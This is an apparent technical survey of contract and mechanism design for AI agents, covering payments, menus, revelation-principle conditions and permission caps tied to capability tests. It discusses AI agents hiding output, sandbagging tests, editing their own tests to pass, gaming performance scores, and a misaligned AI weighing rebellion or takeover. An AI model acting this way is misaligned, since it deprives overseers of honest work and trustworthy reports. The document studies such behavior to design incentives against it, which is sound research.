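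An AI coding agent that writes the tests for its own code is in a similar position. A slightly lenient test suite can raise the price of good work even if all the code is good. In the example, the firm should pay up to 0.1 per task for a test of its own. A real coding agent may also be harder to deal with than the one in the model, which has to commit to its measure before it hears the firm's offer. An agent that can edit the tests later might make them easier to pass and skip the work.

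### Small payments and saturating utility

So far, the agent has valued every unit of payment equally, but some agents might value the first small amount highly and anything beyond it hardly at all. Suppose an agent values w units of resources at 1 − e^(−10w), which rises steeply and then levels off just below 1. About 0.07 units are then enough to cover an effort cost of 0.5, because 1 − e^(−0.7) is about 0.5. An agent that values w units at w would need 0.5 units. On a task worth 1, the firm therefore keeps about 0.93 with the first agent, compared with 0.5 with the second.

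The same curve also means that no payment, however large, can cover an effort cost of 1 or more. An agent that is content with 0.07 units of pay is equally content with 0.07 units of hidden output.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) makes the case for training AI systems to have preferences of this shape. Forethought is a research organization, and its main concern is that a misaligned AI system might try to seize power. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe, then only an offer of more than half the universe would keep it cooperative. Forethought proposes that developers instead aim for the utility function

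u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly it has enough. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with this function accepts the same bets whether it is rich or poor.

In Forethought's main example, α is 0.01. The AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 50% and bring it unlimited wealth, which is worth almost exactly 1 to it. A failed rebellion would leave it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay the promised sum x. It therefore cooperates if

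0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

and an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, $394 today is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. For a system that produces 100 tokens a second, this comes to roughly 0.1% of what leading companies charged for their best models in 2026.

The less the AI trusts the firm to pay, the more the firm must offer. By the same formula, $180 would be enough if the AI put the chance of payment at 60%, and $70 if it were certain of payment. If it put the chance at 50% or less, no sum would be enough. The offer needed also depends on how likely concealment is to succeed. The AI may prefer a small payment to concealment that often fails, but not to concealment that is more likely to succeed than the firm is to pay. A firm that relies on small payments therefore still needs a way to catch hidden output.

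Forethought also applies the argument to sandbagging. Suppose that solving a safety problem honestly would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would need almost 2% of the universe as compensation, while the AI with α = 0.01 would need $1.99. Forethought suggests paying later for work that nobody can yet evaluate. An AI that sees a 51% chance that the promise will be kept and has to wait five years would need about $633 instead of $394.

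These figures come from a curve that shows only which gambles the AI prefers, and Forethought warns against using it to infer how hard the AI will work. An AI could value its thousandth dollar very little as a stake in a bet and still work as hard for it as for its first. So the figure of 0.07 units depends on the assumption that effort and resources trade off on a single scale, an assumption Forethought's argument does not need.

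The AI must also not be too easily satisfied. With α = 0.01, it would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of successfully stealing $10. With α = 0.1, it would steal the $10. This may be the more relevant failure for a firm worried about withholding, because an agent is much more likely to keep a little of its output every day than to try to conquer the world.

### Whether developers can train and verify such preferences

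Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this utility function, with α = 0.01, into two Qwen models from Alibaba and two Gemma models from Google, of 9 to 31 billion parameters. They wrote twelve versions of a short character description, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They used a copy of each model with the description in its prompt as a teacher, and trained the original model to respond as the teacher did, but without the description.

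One test question shows how extreme the target is. The model has to imagine it has $70,000 in the bank. Option A gives it an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. Option B gives it a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The correct answer for α = 0.01 is A, even though the average gain is about $14,000 for A and $679,000 for B.

All four models could follow the description when it was in the prompt. Training made the Gemma models behave almost exactly like their teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less on average. When the researchers changed the format of the training questions, the best Qwen versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original format. Those are the best of twelve versions, so they probably overstate how well the method works. For the Gemma models,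 training on the original format worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favorable gambles that it should have accepted under the target function.

As a side effect of training, all four models became more inclined to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This would make deferred payment more expensive, but perhaps not by much. The work that Forethought prices at $633 would cost about $3,000 if the AI discounted the future at 50% a year instead of 10%. The preference for earlier rewards could matter more for withholding, because hidden output is available to the agent immediately, while its pay may come later.

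Every question in these tests was hypothetical, and nobody paid the models anything. Dhoot and colleagues leave open whether the trained preferences are coherent enough for payments to secure the models' cooperation. Accounts of earlier experiments that trained models on small gambles and tested them on enormous ones also differ somewhat in tone. Forethought says the risk aversion generalized "substantially (though imperfectly)", while Dhoot and colleagues call the generalization partial.

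Untrained models are far less risk-averse than the target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value various models would give up to avoid a gamble. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million. For an even chance of $10 million, a 15% discount means accepting $4.25 million for certain, while an AI with α = 0.01 would accept $70. If the 15% figure reflected constant absolute risk aversion, α would be about 0.00000006, and the $394 offer would become about $65 million.

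The models grew more cautious as the stakes rose, so a test at one scale is weak evidence of behavior at another. In Forethought's example, an AI with α = 0.000001 is nearly indifferent between $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so on bets of that size it looks just like an AI with no risk aversion. Yet an offer of $3.94 million would keep the first AI from rebelling, while the second would require half the universe. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, but grants that a huge gap remains between such tests and a real chance at world domination. It also accepts that an ambitious AI might give risk-averse answers just to get through training.

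A developer could avoid real payments by training the AI to be satisfied with a certain number of points, which cost nothing to award. Forethought rejects this because the AI might also have an unlimited desire for something else. Unlike points, money and compute are useful for almost any goal, so an AI that is truly easy to satisfy with money should be easy to satisfy in general. That is plausible for an AI that reasons well about what money can buy, but the experiments so far don't test it.

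The firm could therefore try paying the research agent a small amount, since this costs little, but it shouldn't plan on that being enough.

### Simple shares when the agent's options are unknown

In the running model, the best flat share earns the firm 25, while a target would earn it 50. But the firm has to know k to set the right target. If k is really 80, making 100 units costs the agent 62.5, so it turns down the 50 on offer and the firm gets nothing. With a share of 0.5, the same agent delivers 40 units and the firm keeps 20. The firm can also deal with unknown productivity by offering several targets. The case for a flat share is stronger when the firm does not know what the agent can do at all.

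In the earlier example with three actions, the best contract paid the agent only for an outcome worth 7 and left the principal with 3.5. The best flat share leaves the principal with 3. (A share of 0.25 gets it the action that yields 4 on average and a share of 0.5 gets it the one that yields 6, and both work out to 3.)

Suppose the agent has a free shortcut that the principal doesn't know about. The shortcut yields 7 slightly more than one time in six, and nothing otherwise. Under the best contract, the agent nets 0.5 from honest work and slightly more from the shortcut, so it takes the shortcut, and the principal's average falls from 3.5 to about 0.67. With a share of 0.5, the agent nets 1 from honest work and about 0.58 from the shortcut, so it keeps working honestly.

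Paying the agent a share s of the output's value protects the principal by tying their gains together. Suppose the agent can net U from an action the principal knows about. It will switch to an unknown action only if that nets it at least U. Since costs can't be negative, its pay must then be at least U on average. The output must therefore be worth at least U/s on average, which leaves the principal at least (1 − s)U/s. With s = 0.5 and U = 1, the principal gets at least 1 on average, whatever else the agent can do. A share of about 0.58 gives the highest guarantee in this example, 1.07.

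In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll proved that if the principal knows some of the agent's actions and the agent may have any others, no contract can guarantee the principal more than the best flat share does. Dütting and colleagues present this result and give another reason to prefer flat shares, which is that a principal can find a good one by trial and error. Setting the share slightly too high reduces the principal's return only a little, but setting it slightly too low may lose the action the principal wanted. The running model has the same asymmetry around λ. With more elaborate contracts, a principal that learns by experiment may need an impractical number of attempts.

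A flat share is simple, but Dütting and colleagues also report that, with n possible actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best flat share. The gap gets that large only when costs and rewards differ enormously from one action to the next.

Carroll's setting seems to suit AI agents, because nobody can list everything such an agent might do. But his guarantee assumes that the principal sees the outcome. If the agent can hide output, it may prefer an action that gives the principal nothing, and the share must be at least λ to rule this out. The guarantee also assumes that the agent benefits from its actions only through its pay. If some action gives the agent a separate benefit b, it might take that action for pay of only U − b, and the principal is guaranteed nothing if b is as large as U.

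### An owner who can choose only the agent's capacity

A firm that rents an agent may be unable to influence what the agent values or offer it a share of what it produces. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an owner in this position, who knows what the agent wants but takes its reward as given and decides only how much computing capacity to give it.

The agent splits its capacity A between useful work and an unauthorized task. If it diverts b, it gets

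m × profit(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

The first term is the firm's expected profit, which the agent values as the owner does, and m is the fraction of profit that the firm expects to keep after possible losses. The second term is a score the owner doesn't care about, such as passing a performance test without solving the underlying problem. The first bit of diverted capacity earns ψ/b₀, and each further bit earns less. The agent diverts capacity until the next bit would add as much to profit as to the score.

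An agent with the wrong objective may still divert nothing. In Pinter's main numerical example, diversion starts out worth 0.23 per unit of capacity, and useful work is worth 0.20 when nobody diverts. If a slightly lower ψ brought the starting value of diversion below 0.20, there would be an equilibrium with no diversion.

Market prices limit diversion further. If agents throughout the economy divert more, firms have less useful computing and want fewer workers to go with it, so wages fall. Cheaper labor makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less. This works only because the agents care about profit.

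The risk of disaster has an effect in the other direction. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a disaster that hits every firm, and cites the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 as an example of harm spreading beyond an agent's owner. The disaster destroys profits but not the agents' scores, so agents that expect a lot of diversion expect little profit to survive and have more reason to divert. In Pinter's numerical example, diversion can sustain itself at 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. This example is extreme because the disaster destroys 99% of output.

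Adding capacity, the one thing the owner controls, also produces less useful work than it appears to from inside a single firm. At the 3% equilibrium, Pinter's formulas imply that an owner who adds a little capacity alone can expect the agent to put about 92% of it to useful work. If all owners add capacity together, that share falls to about 77%, because wages and the risk of disaster both rise. Each owner ignores its effect on the others, so together they install too much. In one illustration, they install 1 unit when about 0.86 would be best for people overall. This can reverse in an economy with two sectors, because more capacity in one can make the other's output scarcer and draw its agents back to useful work.

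Pinter also considers owners who pay to verify what their agents do. If every owner verifies more and keeps the same capacity, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. Moving some spending from capacity to verification can still leave people better off. How much this matters depends on quantities nobody has measured. Pinter used frontier language models to generate plausible values, and their central estimates implied a single equilibrium with fairly little diversion. These are AI systems' rough estimates of how AI systems behave, so they are weak evidence that the problem is small.

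## Offering a menu when productivity is unknown

A firm that doesn't know the agent's productivity can't be sure of setting the right target, but it can offer a menu of targets, each with its own payment, and let the agent choose. A good menu leads the agent to reveal its productivity by its choice, though the firm has to pay for this.

Suppose the research agent's k is either 100 or 50, with equal chance, and only the agent knows which. Undelivered output is again useless to the agent (λ = 0), and the agent gets nothing if it refuses.

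A firm that knew k would pay the stronger agent 50 for 100 units and the weaker agent 25 for 50 units, and would earn 37.5 on average. If the firm doesn't know k and lets the agent choose between these offers, the stronger agent takes the smaller one because it gives the agent a rent of 12.5, while the larger gives it none. The firm then earns 25 from either agent.

### The best menu for two types

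Let the menu offer the stronger agent a payment of t_H for y_H units, and the weaker agent t_L for y_L units. The weaker agent accepts its option if

t_L − y_L²/100 ≥ 0

and the stronger agent prefers its own option to the weaker agent's if

t_H − y_H²/200 ≥ t_L − y_L²/200

The firm lowers both payments until these two conditions hold with equality (economists say they "bind"). Together they ensure that the stronger agent will also accept, because it can always do the weaker agent's job for less. The weaker agent must also not want the larger option, which is easy to check at the end.

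When the weaker agent just breaks even, the payment t_L is y_L²/100. The stronger agent could make the same units for half that amount and keep the rest, so the firm has to leave it a rent of y_L²/200. Because this rent depends only on what the firm asks of the weaker agent, the firm should ask the stronger agent for the efficient 100 units.

Asking the weaker agent for slightly more output adds 1 − y_L/50 per unit to the surplus from that agent, but also adds y_L/100 per unit to the stronger agent's rent. Since the two agents are equally likely, the firm does best when these two amounts are equal, at y_L = 33.3.

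| Terms | Asked of weaker agent | Stronger agent's rent | Firm earns from stronger | Firm earns from weaker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm knows k | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Menu with efficient outputs | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 | 31.25 |
| Best menu | 33.3 | 5.6 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| Offer to stronger agent only | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 25 |

Under the best menu, the firm pays 55.6 for 100 units or 11.1 for 33.3 units. The weaker agent won't take the larger option, because producing 100 units would cost it 100.

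The firm gains by asking the weaker agent for less than the efficient output because the agent's last few units are worth barely more than they cost to produce. Cutting its target from 50 to 49 loses only 0.01 of surplus and saves about 0.5 in rent. As the target falls, each further cut loses more surplus and saves less rent. At a target of 33.3, the firm earns 4.2 less than the full-information average, of which 2.8 is rent and 1.4 is surplus lost because the weaker agent produces less than the efficient amount. So when a firm receives three analyses from an agent that could efficiently make five, its own terms may have caused the shortfall.

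The best target for the weaker agent also depends on p, the chance that the agent is the stronger one. The target is 100(1 − p)/(2 − p), which is 47 units when p is 10% and 9 when p is 90%. It is lower at 90% because the firm is then more likely to pay the stronger agent's rent than to receive the weaker agent's output.

Sometimes the firm should make an offer that only the stronger agent will accept. Suppose either agent could get 20 by refusing. With both options on the menu, the firm would earn only 2.2 from the weaker agent and would owe the stronger one a rent of 5.6 on top of the 20, so it would earn 13.3 on average. A single offer of 70 for 100 units, which the weaker agent would refuse, would earn the firm 15 on average.

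### Virtual surplus

The same reasoning works for any number of types. The firm asks the most productive type for its efficient output and every other type for less than its efficient output, because output from a type raises the rent of every more productive type. The standard treatment of this trade-off between efficiency and rent is a 1986 model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) starts from this model and describes it as a contract problem in which the agent's effort and cost are both private.

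Suppose k can take any value in a range. Let F(k) be the chance that productivity is k or lower, and f(k) the density at k. The firm then chooses each type's output to maximize the virtual surplus:

y − y²/(2k) − [(1 − F(k))/f(k)] × y²/(2k²)

The first two terms are the ordinary surplus. In the last term, y²/(2k²) is the rate at which rent grows with productivity at k. Every type above k collects that increase, so the formula multiplies it by their probability, 1 − F(k), and divides by f(k) to express it per agent of type k. For the most productive type, 1 − F(k) is zero, so the virtual surplus equals the ordinary surplus. In the two-type case, the virtual surplus from the weaker agent is y − y²/100 − y²/200, so the firm sets the target as if that agent's productivity were 33.3.

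If k is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100, the firm's best target for each agent is k²/100 units. That is 100 units for an agent with k = 100, 64 for one with k = 80, and 25 for one with k = 50. The firm can reach all these targets with one payment schedule, which pays 6.25 for the first 25 units and then a rate per extra unit that rises from 0.5 to 1 as deliveries approach 100. Each agent stops where the rate equals its own cost of another unit. The firm earns 29.2 on average, compared with 37.5 if it knew k and 18.75 with the best flat share.

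For some distributions of types, the formula would assign a more productive type a lower output target than a less productive one. When any type can choose any option, no payments can get both types to choose the targets meant for them, so the firm has to give neighboring types the same target.

### When the agent can keep the difference

These menus assume that an agent posing as a weaker one has no use for its spare capacity. Now suppose that undelivered output is as good to the agent as payment (λ = 1), and that the firm sees only deliveries. As in the full-information benchmark, the firm can enforce whatever quota the agent accepts. (Without enforcement, an agent with λ = 1 would keep everything.)

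Each option is now a quota with a payment, and the agent cares only about the quota minus the payment, unless the quota exceeds what it would make anyway. Delivering 50 units for a payment of 25 leaves it as well off as delivering 25 for nothing. Whatever its productivity, the agent prefers the option with the smallest difference, so the menu works like a single fee.

The weaker agent makes 50 units at a cost of 25, so it can pay at most 25. The stronger agent makes 100 at a cost of 50, so it can pay up to 50. A fee of 25 earns the firm 25 from either agent. A fee of 50 also earns 25 on average, because only the stronger agent can pay it and the firm faces that agent half the time. No other fee earns more on average.

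Hidden output alone would not hurt the firm. If it knew k, it could charge the stronger agent 50 and the weaker one 25, for an average of 37.5. Hidden productivity alone lowers that average to 33.3, and hiding both lowers it to 25. When output is visible, a stronger agent that poses as a weaker one has to leave capacity idle, and the firm can make posing less attractive by asking the weaker agent for less. When output is hidden, the stronger agent still makes 100 units and keeps whatever it doesn't owe. Its advantage over the weaker agent is 25 at any fee both accept, so the firm cannot reduce it.

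With a fee of 25, both agents produce efficiently and the average total surplus is 37.5, compared with 36.1 under the best menu with visible output. The firm still earns less because the stronger agent keeps 25.

Between these extremes, hidden output matters only when λ exceeds one third. Below that, an agent posing as the weaker one would gain nothing by making more than the 33.3 units it delivers. The best quota for the weaker agent is 25(1 + λ) when λ is above one third.

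| λ | Quota for weaker agent | Stronger agent's rent | Firm's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 33.3 | 5.6 | 33.3 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 7.8 | 32.8 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

As λ rises, the firm sets a higher quota for the weaker agent. Lowering the quota becomes a poor way to reduce rent, because a stronger agent that poses as the weaker one can keep the output that the lower quota doesn't require it to hand over.

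### A framework for unknown preferences and capabilities

An AI agent may differ from what the firm expects in more than its productivity. In the framework Bergemann and colleagues published in September 2026, an agent's type consists of its preferences, its beliefs about the world, and its capabilities, which include the actions it can take and the information it will receive about its task. The designer knows none of these for sure, but has a view of how likely each type is.

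The agent first reports a type, and the designer responds with a recommended plan and a schedule of rewards. The agent then privately learns something about the task and acts. The report can be a statement, a test score, a request for approval, an interview answer or a record from a trial deployment, as long as the designer bases later terms on it. A reward of minus infinity represents a prohibition, so the framework also covers permissions.

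Under one-sided imitation, an agent can conceal a capability but not fake one. Bergemann and colleagues take this rule from Green and Laffont's *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986), where the messages an agent can send depend on its true type.

If only the stronger agent can pose as the other, the two-type menu stays the same, because the weaker agent didn't want the larger option anyway. The restriction matters if the firm wants less from the stronger agent than from the weaker one, perhaps because the stronger agent's work is harder to check. Say the firm wants 20 units from the stronger agent and 50 from the weaker one, and pays the weaker one 25. The stronger agent could gain 12.5 by taking the weaker agent's option, so the firm must pay it 14.5 for 20 units that cost it 2. Those 20 units would cost the weaker agent only 4, so it would gain 10.5 by posing as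 the stronger one. While both options are open to both agents, no payments can get each agent to choose its own. If the 20-unit option requires passing a test that the weaker agent can't pass, each agent takes its own option.

### The revelation principle and where it fails

The revelation principle narrows the designer's search through the many possible combinations of questions, tests and rewards. In the version that Bergemann and colleagues prove, if a designer can get an outcome with any one-round system of messages and rewards, it can also get that outcome from a mechanism in which the agent honestly reports its type and then follows the designer's recommendation. In the proof, the designer asks for the agent's type, works out what that type would have done under the original system, and recommends that. Any lie under the new mechanism is equivalent to a deviation that the agent could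 have made under the original system but had no reason to make.

The last step requires that if type A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. Green and Laffont's version of this requirement is the Nested Range Condition. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) describes it as necessary and sufficient for the revelation principle to hold in their setting.

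If a firm's check for sandbagging is imperfect, the firm could find that it gets the outcome it wants only by letting some agents lie about their ability. Suppose three agents can make 100, 70 and 40 units, and the firm notices underperformance only when it exceeds 35 units. The strongest agent can pass as the middle one, and the middle one can pass as the weakest, but the strongest can't pass as the weakest. If the firm wants to give extra compute to the two less capable agents, it can offer the compute to any agent that makes 40 units. The middle agent will underperform to get it, while the strongest would get caught. If the firm also offers the compute for making 70 units, so that the middle agent can be honest, the strongest agent will underperform and claim it too.

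Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that capabilities work like certificates, which an agent can withhold but not forge. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that this condition may be too restrictive, so they also study mechanisms that don't rely on truthful reports. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding the best such mechanism is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if there are only two possible outcomes and every type wants the same thing.

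Bergemann and colleagues also require honesty and obedience to be an equilibrium, but not necessarily the only one. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) shows that considering only truthful mechanisms can hurt a principal who doesn't judge each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The paper's counterexample has two agents. With a single agent, the problem is mostly ties, such as the stronger agent's indifference between the two options on the best menu, and the firm can break a tie with a small extra payment.

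### Lying and then disobeying

A mechanism that deters dishonesty and disobedience separately may not deter them together. Suppose the firm offers the best menu for λ = 0, but the stronger agent values undelivered output at 0.8. If it honestly takes the larger option, it delivers 100 units and earns a rent of 5.6. Making more units to keep would cost it more than they are worth to it. If it poses as the weaker agent by taking the smaller option, and makes only the 33.3 units it owes, it also earns 5.6. But if it takes the smaller option, makes 80 units and keeps 46.7, it earns 16.4, which is 11.1 in payment plus 37.3 in kept output, minus 32 in production costs.

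To rule out such combinations, Bergemann and colleagues use two conditions on cycles, one of which applies within a report. Suppose that after accepting the terms, the research agent learns whether today's dataset is easy (k = 100) or hard (k = 50). The firm wants 60 units from an easy dataset and 40 from a hard one. The extra 20 units cost the agent 10 on an easy dataset and 20 on a hard one, so any bonus between 10 and 20 for those units gets the agent to produce these amounts. If the firm instead wanted 60 units from hard datasets and 40 from easy ones, no bonus would work, because it would have to be at least 20 to get the extra units from a hard dataset and at most 10 to avoid getting them from an easy one.

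In general, imagine passing the prescribed actions around a ring of signals, so that the agent takes after each signal the action prescribed for the next. Leaving rewards aside, this must not make the agent better off in total. Let U(a, s) be the agent's expected payoff from action a after signal s, before any reward, and let a(s) be the prescribed action. For every cycle of signals s₁, …, s_K that returns to s₁, the condition is

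Σᵢ [U(a(sᵢ), sᵢ) − U(a(sᵢ₊₁), sᵢ)] ≥ 0

The rewards cancel because each action's reward appears on both sides of the comparison. If the condition holds for every cycle, suitable rewards exist.

The other condition applies the same test to reports. Let G(t, t′) be what type t can expect from the terms for type t′, before any fixed payment that comes with the report. This value assumes that the agent lies and then acts however suits it best, so it includes the gain from disobeying. For every cycle of types t₁, …, t_K in which each type can pass as the next, the condition is

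Σᵢ [G(tᵢ, tᵢ) − G(tᵢ, tᵢ₊₁)] ≥ 0

On the best menu with λ = 0, the two agents' production costs add up to 61.1. If they swapped quotas, the total would be 105.6, so the condition holds strictly. If λ = 1 and both quotas are at most 50, swapping them doesn't change the total cost. The condition then holds only with equality, so the firm can't give one agent a better net deal without the other wanting it too.

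Bergemann and colleagues show that if both conditions hold for some choice of rewards within each report, then rewards that depend only on the report and the action can achieve the policy. A computer can check this efficiently for any given policy, but finding the best policy is harder. They generalize a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet for the case where the agent learns nothing new after reporting and any type can claim to be any other.

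These conditions determine whether suitable rewards exist, but not whether they are worth the output the firm must give up. When an agent can only understate its capability, no cycle runs from a more capable type to a less capable one and back, so the condition on reports doesn't limit how the firm treats them relative to each other. The designer can reward the more capable type enough to make it honest. That is sufficient when the designer loses nothing by giving rewards, but the research agent's firm has to give up output. In the two-type menu, if the weaker agent just breaks even, the construction in the proof gives the stronger agent y_L²/200, the same information rent as before.

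*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) combines these costs in a model where the agent's type can change over time. Tian separates the usual information rent from a verification rent, which can arise when the agent can make only some false claims. Hidden action usually limits which outcomes the principal can achieve, rather than adding another rent. As a result, even the most productive type may produce less than the efficient amount, although the basic menu never distorts its output.

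### How far the assumptions hold

The menu depends on a known distribution of types, but a mistake about the odds doesn't reduce the firm's earnings much. Suppose the firm believes the two types are equally likely when 90% of agents are really the stronger type. It earns 42.2 on average from its menu, compared with 45.5 from the best menu at the true odds.

A mistake about the types themselves can be much worse. If the stronger agent's k is 99 instead of 100, it nets 5.1 from the larger option and 5.5 from the smaller one. It therefore chooses the smaller option and delivers 33.3 units instead of 100, and the firm's earnings from it fall from 44.4 to 22.2. Adding 5 to the payment for 100 units would keep any agent with k of at least 90 on the larger option, so a firm that is at all unsure about the types should add some margin to that payment. The schedule with a gradually rising rate is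 also safer, since an agent with k = 99 would deliver 98 units.

A firm may also not know which features of a task make it costly. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the agent knows of a measure that tracks its costs, and the firm is unaware that the measure exists. The agent decides whether to reveal it before learning the cost of any particular task. Suppose a task is worth 100 to the firm and costs the agent 20, 50, 70 or 84, with equal chance. Without the measure, the firm's best single price is 50, and the agent earns 7.5 on average. If the agent reveals a measure that identifies the two hardest tasks, the firm pays 84 for those and still pays 50 for the others. More tasks get done, and the agent earns 11 on average. If the agent instead reveals a measure that identifies only the easiest task, the firm pays 20 for that one and 70 for the rest, and the agent earns only 5 on average.

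This fits the paper's general finding that agents prefer to reveal measures that single out the hardest tasks and conceal those that single out the easiest. In the example, the firm gains from either measure, but it can expect the agent to reveal only the one that identifies hard tasks.

The firm could instead learn from the agent's choices. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (Dogan, Shen and Aswani, 2023) studies a principal that repeatedly attaches payments to a set of actions and sees only which one the agent takes. Its method doesn't assume any particular distribution of agent types, and over time the principal's average loss per round falls close to zero, compared with a principal that knows the agent's rewards. But the method assumes that the agent's choices reflect a fixed set of rewards. Dogan and colleagues point out that an agent that understands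 the method can earn more by consistently acting as if its rewards were different, so the method may learn these false rewards instead of the real ones.

Treating productivity as a single number can also mislead the firm. Suppose some of the stronger agents value undelivered output at 0.8 and others have no use for it. On the menu for λ = 0, the agents that value it take the smaller option, so the firm can no longer infer from a delivery of 33.3 units that an agent is weak. The firm could get these agents to deliver 100 units by adding 10.9 to the payment for that option, but it would then pay the extra amount to every stronger agent. With the rest of the menu fixed, this is worthwhile only if at least about 49% of the stronger agents value undelivered output. If agents differ in several such ways, types no longer have a natural order from weak to strong. The simple rule about whose output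 to reduce may then fail, although the cycle conditions still apply.

The menu also relies on the agent to choose the option that is best for it. Bergemann and colleagues argue that the agent can do this without understanding the strategy. If developers retrain models whenever they detect misbehavior, the misbehavior that remains will be the kind they don't detect. This selection can make a model appear to misreport strategically even if it never plans to.

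The same argument creates a problem for menus. On the best menu, the stronger agent earns 5.6 from either option, so its rewards give it no reason to learn to choose the larger one, yet the firm loses 22.2 if the agent picks the smaller. Raising the payment for the larger option from 55.6 to 57.6 would create a difference in reward that the agent could learn from, through training or trial and error, and would cost the firm 1 unit on average. Even then, the agent has to believe the firm will honor the menu after the choice reveals the agent's productivity.

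## Tying permissions to capability tests

If an agent's permissions depend on its score on a capability test, the test can work like a menu, because the agent chooses its permissions by choosing how well to perform. The agent may withhold a good score, and its reward for producing one is more freedom to act, such as a higher spending limit or access to more tools.

A developer might test whether the research agent can break into computer systems before deciding how freely it may use the internet. If a high score means tighter limits, an agent that wants to use the internet does better by failing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes the danger that developers may deploy a model with dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards. Kimi K2.6 failed such tests on purpose when a high score meant losing capabilities, though its prompt had told it to fail.

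*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) starts from a model of gambling in which play ends if the player's total reward falls too low. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the agent wants looser limits, and the designer decides how the limits depend on the score.

### Capability, bias and a cap on actions

The designer wants the agent's action a to match a fact about the world, θ (theta), which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For example, θ might be how serious a software flaw is, and a might be how drastic the agent's fix is. The designer loses (a − θ)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The agent sees θ but prefers to go further than the designer wants. It loses (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias.

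The agent's capability c, which lies between 0 and 1, is the highest action it can carry out. The designer doesn't know c, but does know how bias varies with capability, written b(c). Learning c would therefore reveal the bias too.

The designer can only set a cap, the highest action the agent may take. Bergemann and colleagues suggest thinking of it as a limit on spending, tool use or authorization. The agent takes the action it prefers, θ + b, unless that exceeds the cap or its own capability. Other permission rules can sometimes do better than a cap, but in the paper's simulations caps do nearly as well as the best rule.

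If the designer knew the bias, the best cap would be 1 − b. A cap only changes what the agent does when θ is above the cap minus b, and the agent's action is then the cap itself. Values of θ between (cap − b) and 1 are equally likely, so the best single action for them is the midpoint, which equals the cap when the cap is 1 − b. With b = 0.25 and c = 1, a cap of 0.75 reduces the designer's expected loss from 0.052 to 0.042. An agent with c below 1 − b can't reach that cap, so the full-information cap is the smaller of c and 1 − b.

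### Why the cap must never fall as the score rises

Suppose the designer announces a cap for each score. The agent can score below its capability c but not above it, so it can get the cap attached to any score up to c. A higher cap is never worse for the agent, because it still allows everything that a lower one does.

The agent will therefore show its full capability on the test only if no lower score brings a higher cap on its permissions. This must hold for every agent, so the cap must never fall as the score rises. By the revelation principle, the designer loses nothing by considering only schedules that meet this condition. The cap doesn't have to rise, because an agent that gets the same cap for every score has no reason to hide anything.

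The designer should also cap agents that seem too weak to need a cap, because a much stronger agent can score 0.6 on purpose and, without a cap, would then be free to do anything. A cap of 0.6 doesn't affect an agent that can't do anything above 0.6.

### What tests can achieve

Whether tests help depends on how bias varies with capability. If bias falls as capability c rises, 1 − b(c) also rises, so the full-information cap never falls. The designer can then use that cap and do as well as if it knew c.

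In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, an agent with capability c has a bias of b(c) = 0.5 − 0.4c. An agent with c = 1 has a bias of 0.1 and a cap of 0.9, and underperforming on the test would only reduce its permissions. An agent with c = 0.9 has a bias of 0.14 and a cap of 0.86. It would prefer the stronger agent's cap but can't pass the test for it.

If bias rises with capability, the designer may want tighter caps for stronger agents, which is exactly what a truthful schedule rules out. Any difference it can make between agents would give the looser cap to the more biased one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer then can't do better than one common cap for every agent, so the test adds nothing. (No cap is needed if even the strongest agent has c no higher than 1 − b.)

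In the mixed case, the designer has to pool some types, which means giving them the same cap. Bergemann and colleagues find the best schedule by fitting a function z(c) to b(c)² by least squares, where z(c) must never rise or be less than (1 − c)². The best cap is then 1 − √z(c).

Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, and bias follows the curve that Bergemann and colleagues use, rising from 0.08 at either end of that range to 0.48 in the middle. With full information, as c increases, the cap would rise to 0.62, drop to 0.52 at c = 0.75, and then climb to 0.92. The best truthful schedule gives a cap of about 0.57 to every agent with c between 0.57 and 0.84. For c above 0.84, the cap rises to 0.92 as it would with full information, because an agent that passes the hardest tests has shown that it isn't badly biased.

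### An example with rising bias

In this example, c is still uniform on [0.5, 1] and b(c) = c/2, so the strongest agent is the most biased. The full-information cap is the smaller of c and 1 − c/2. It rises to 0.667 at c = 2/3 and falls to 0.5 at c = 1.

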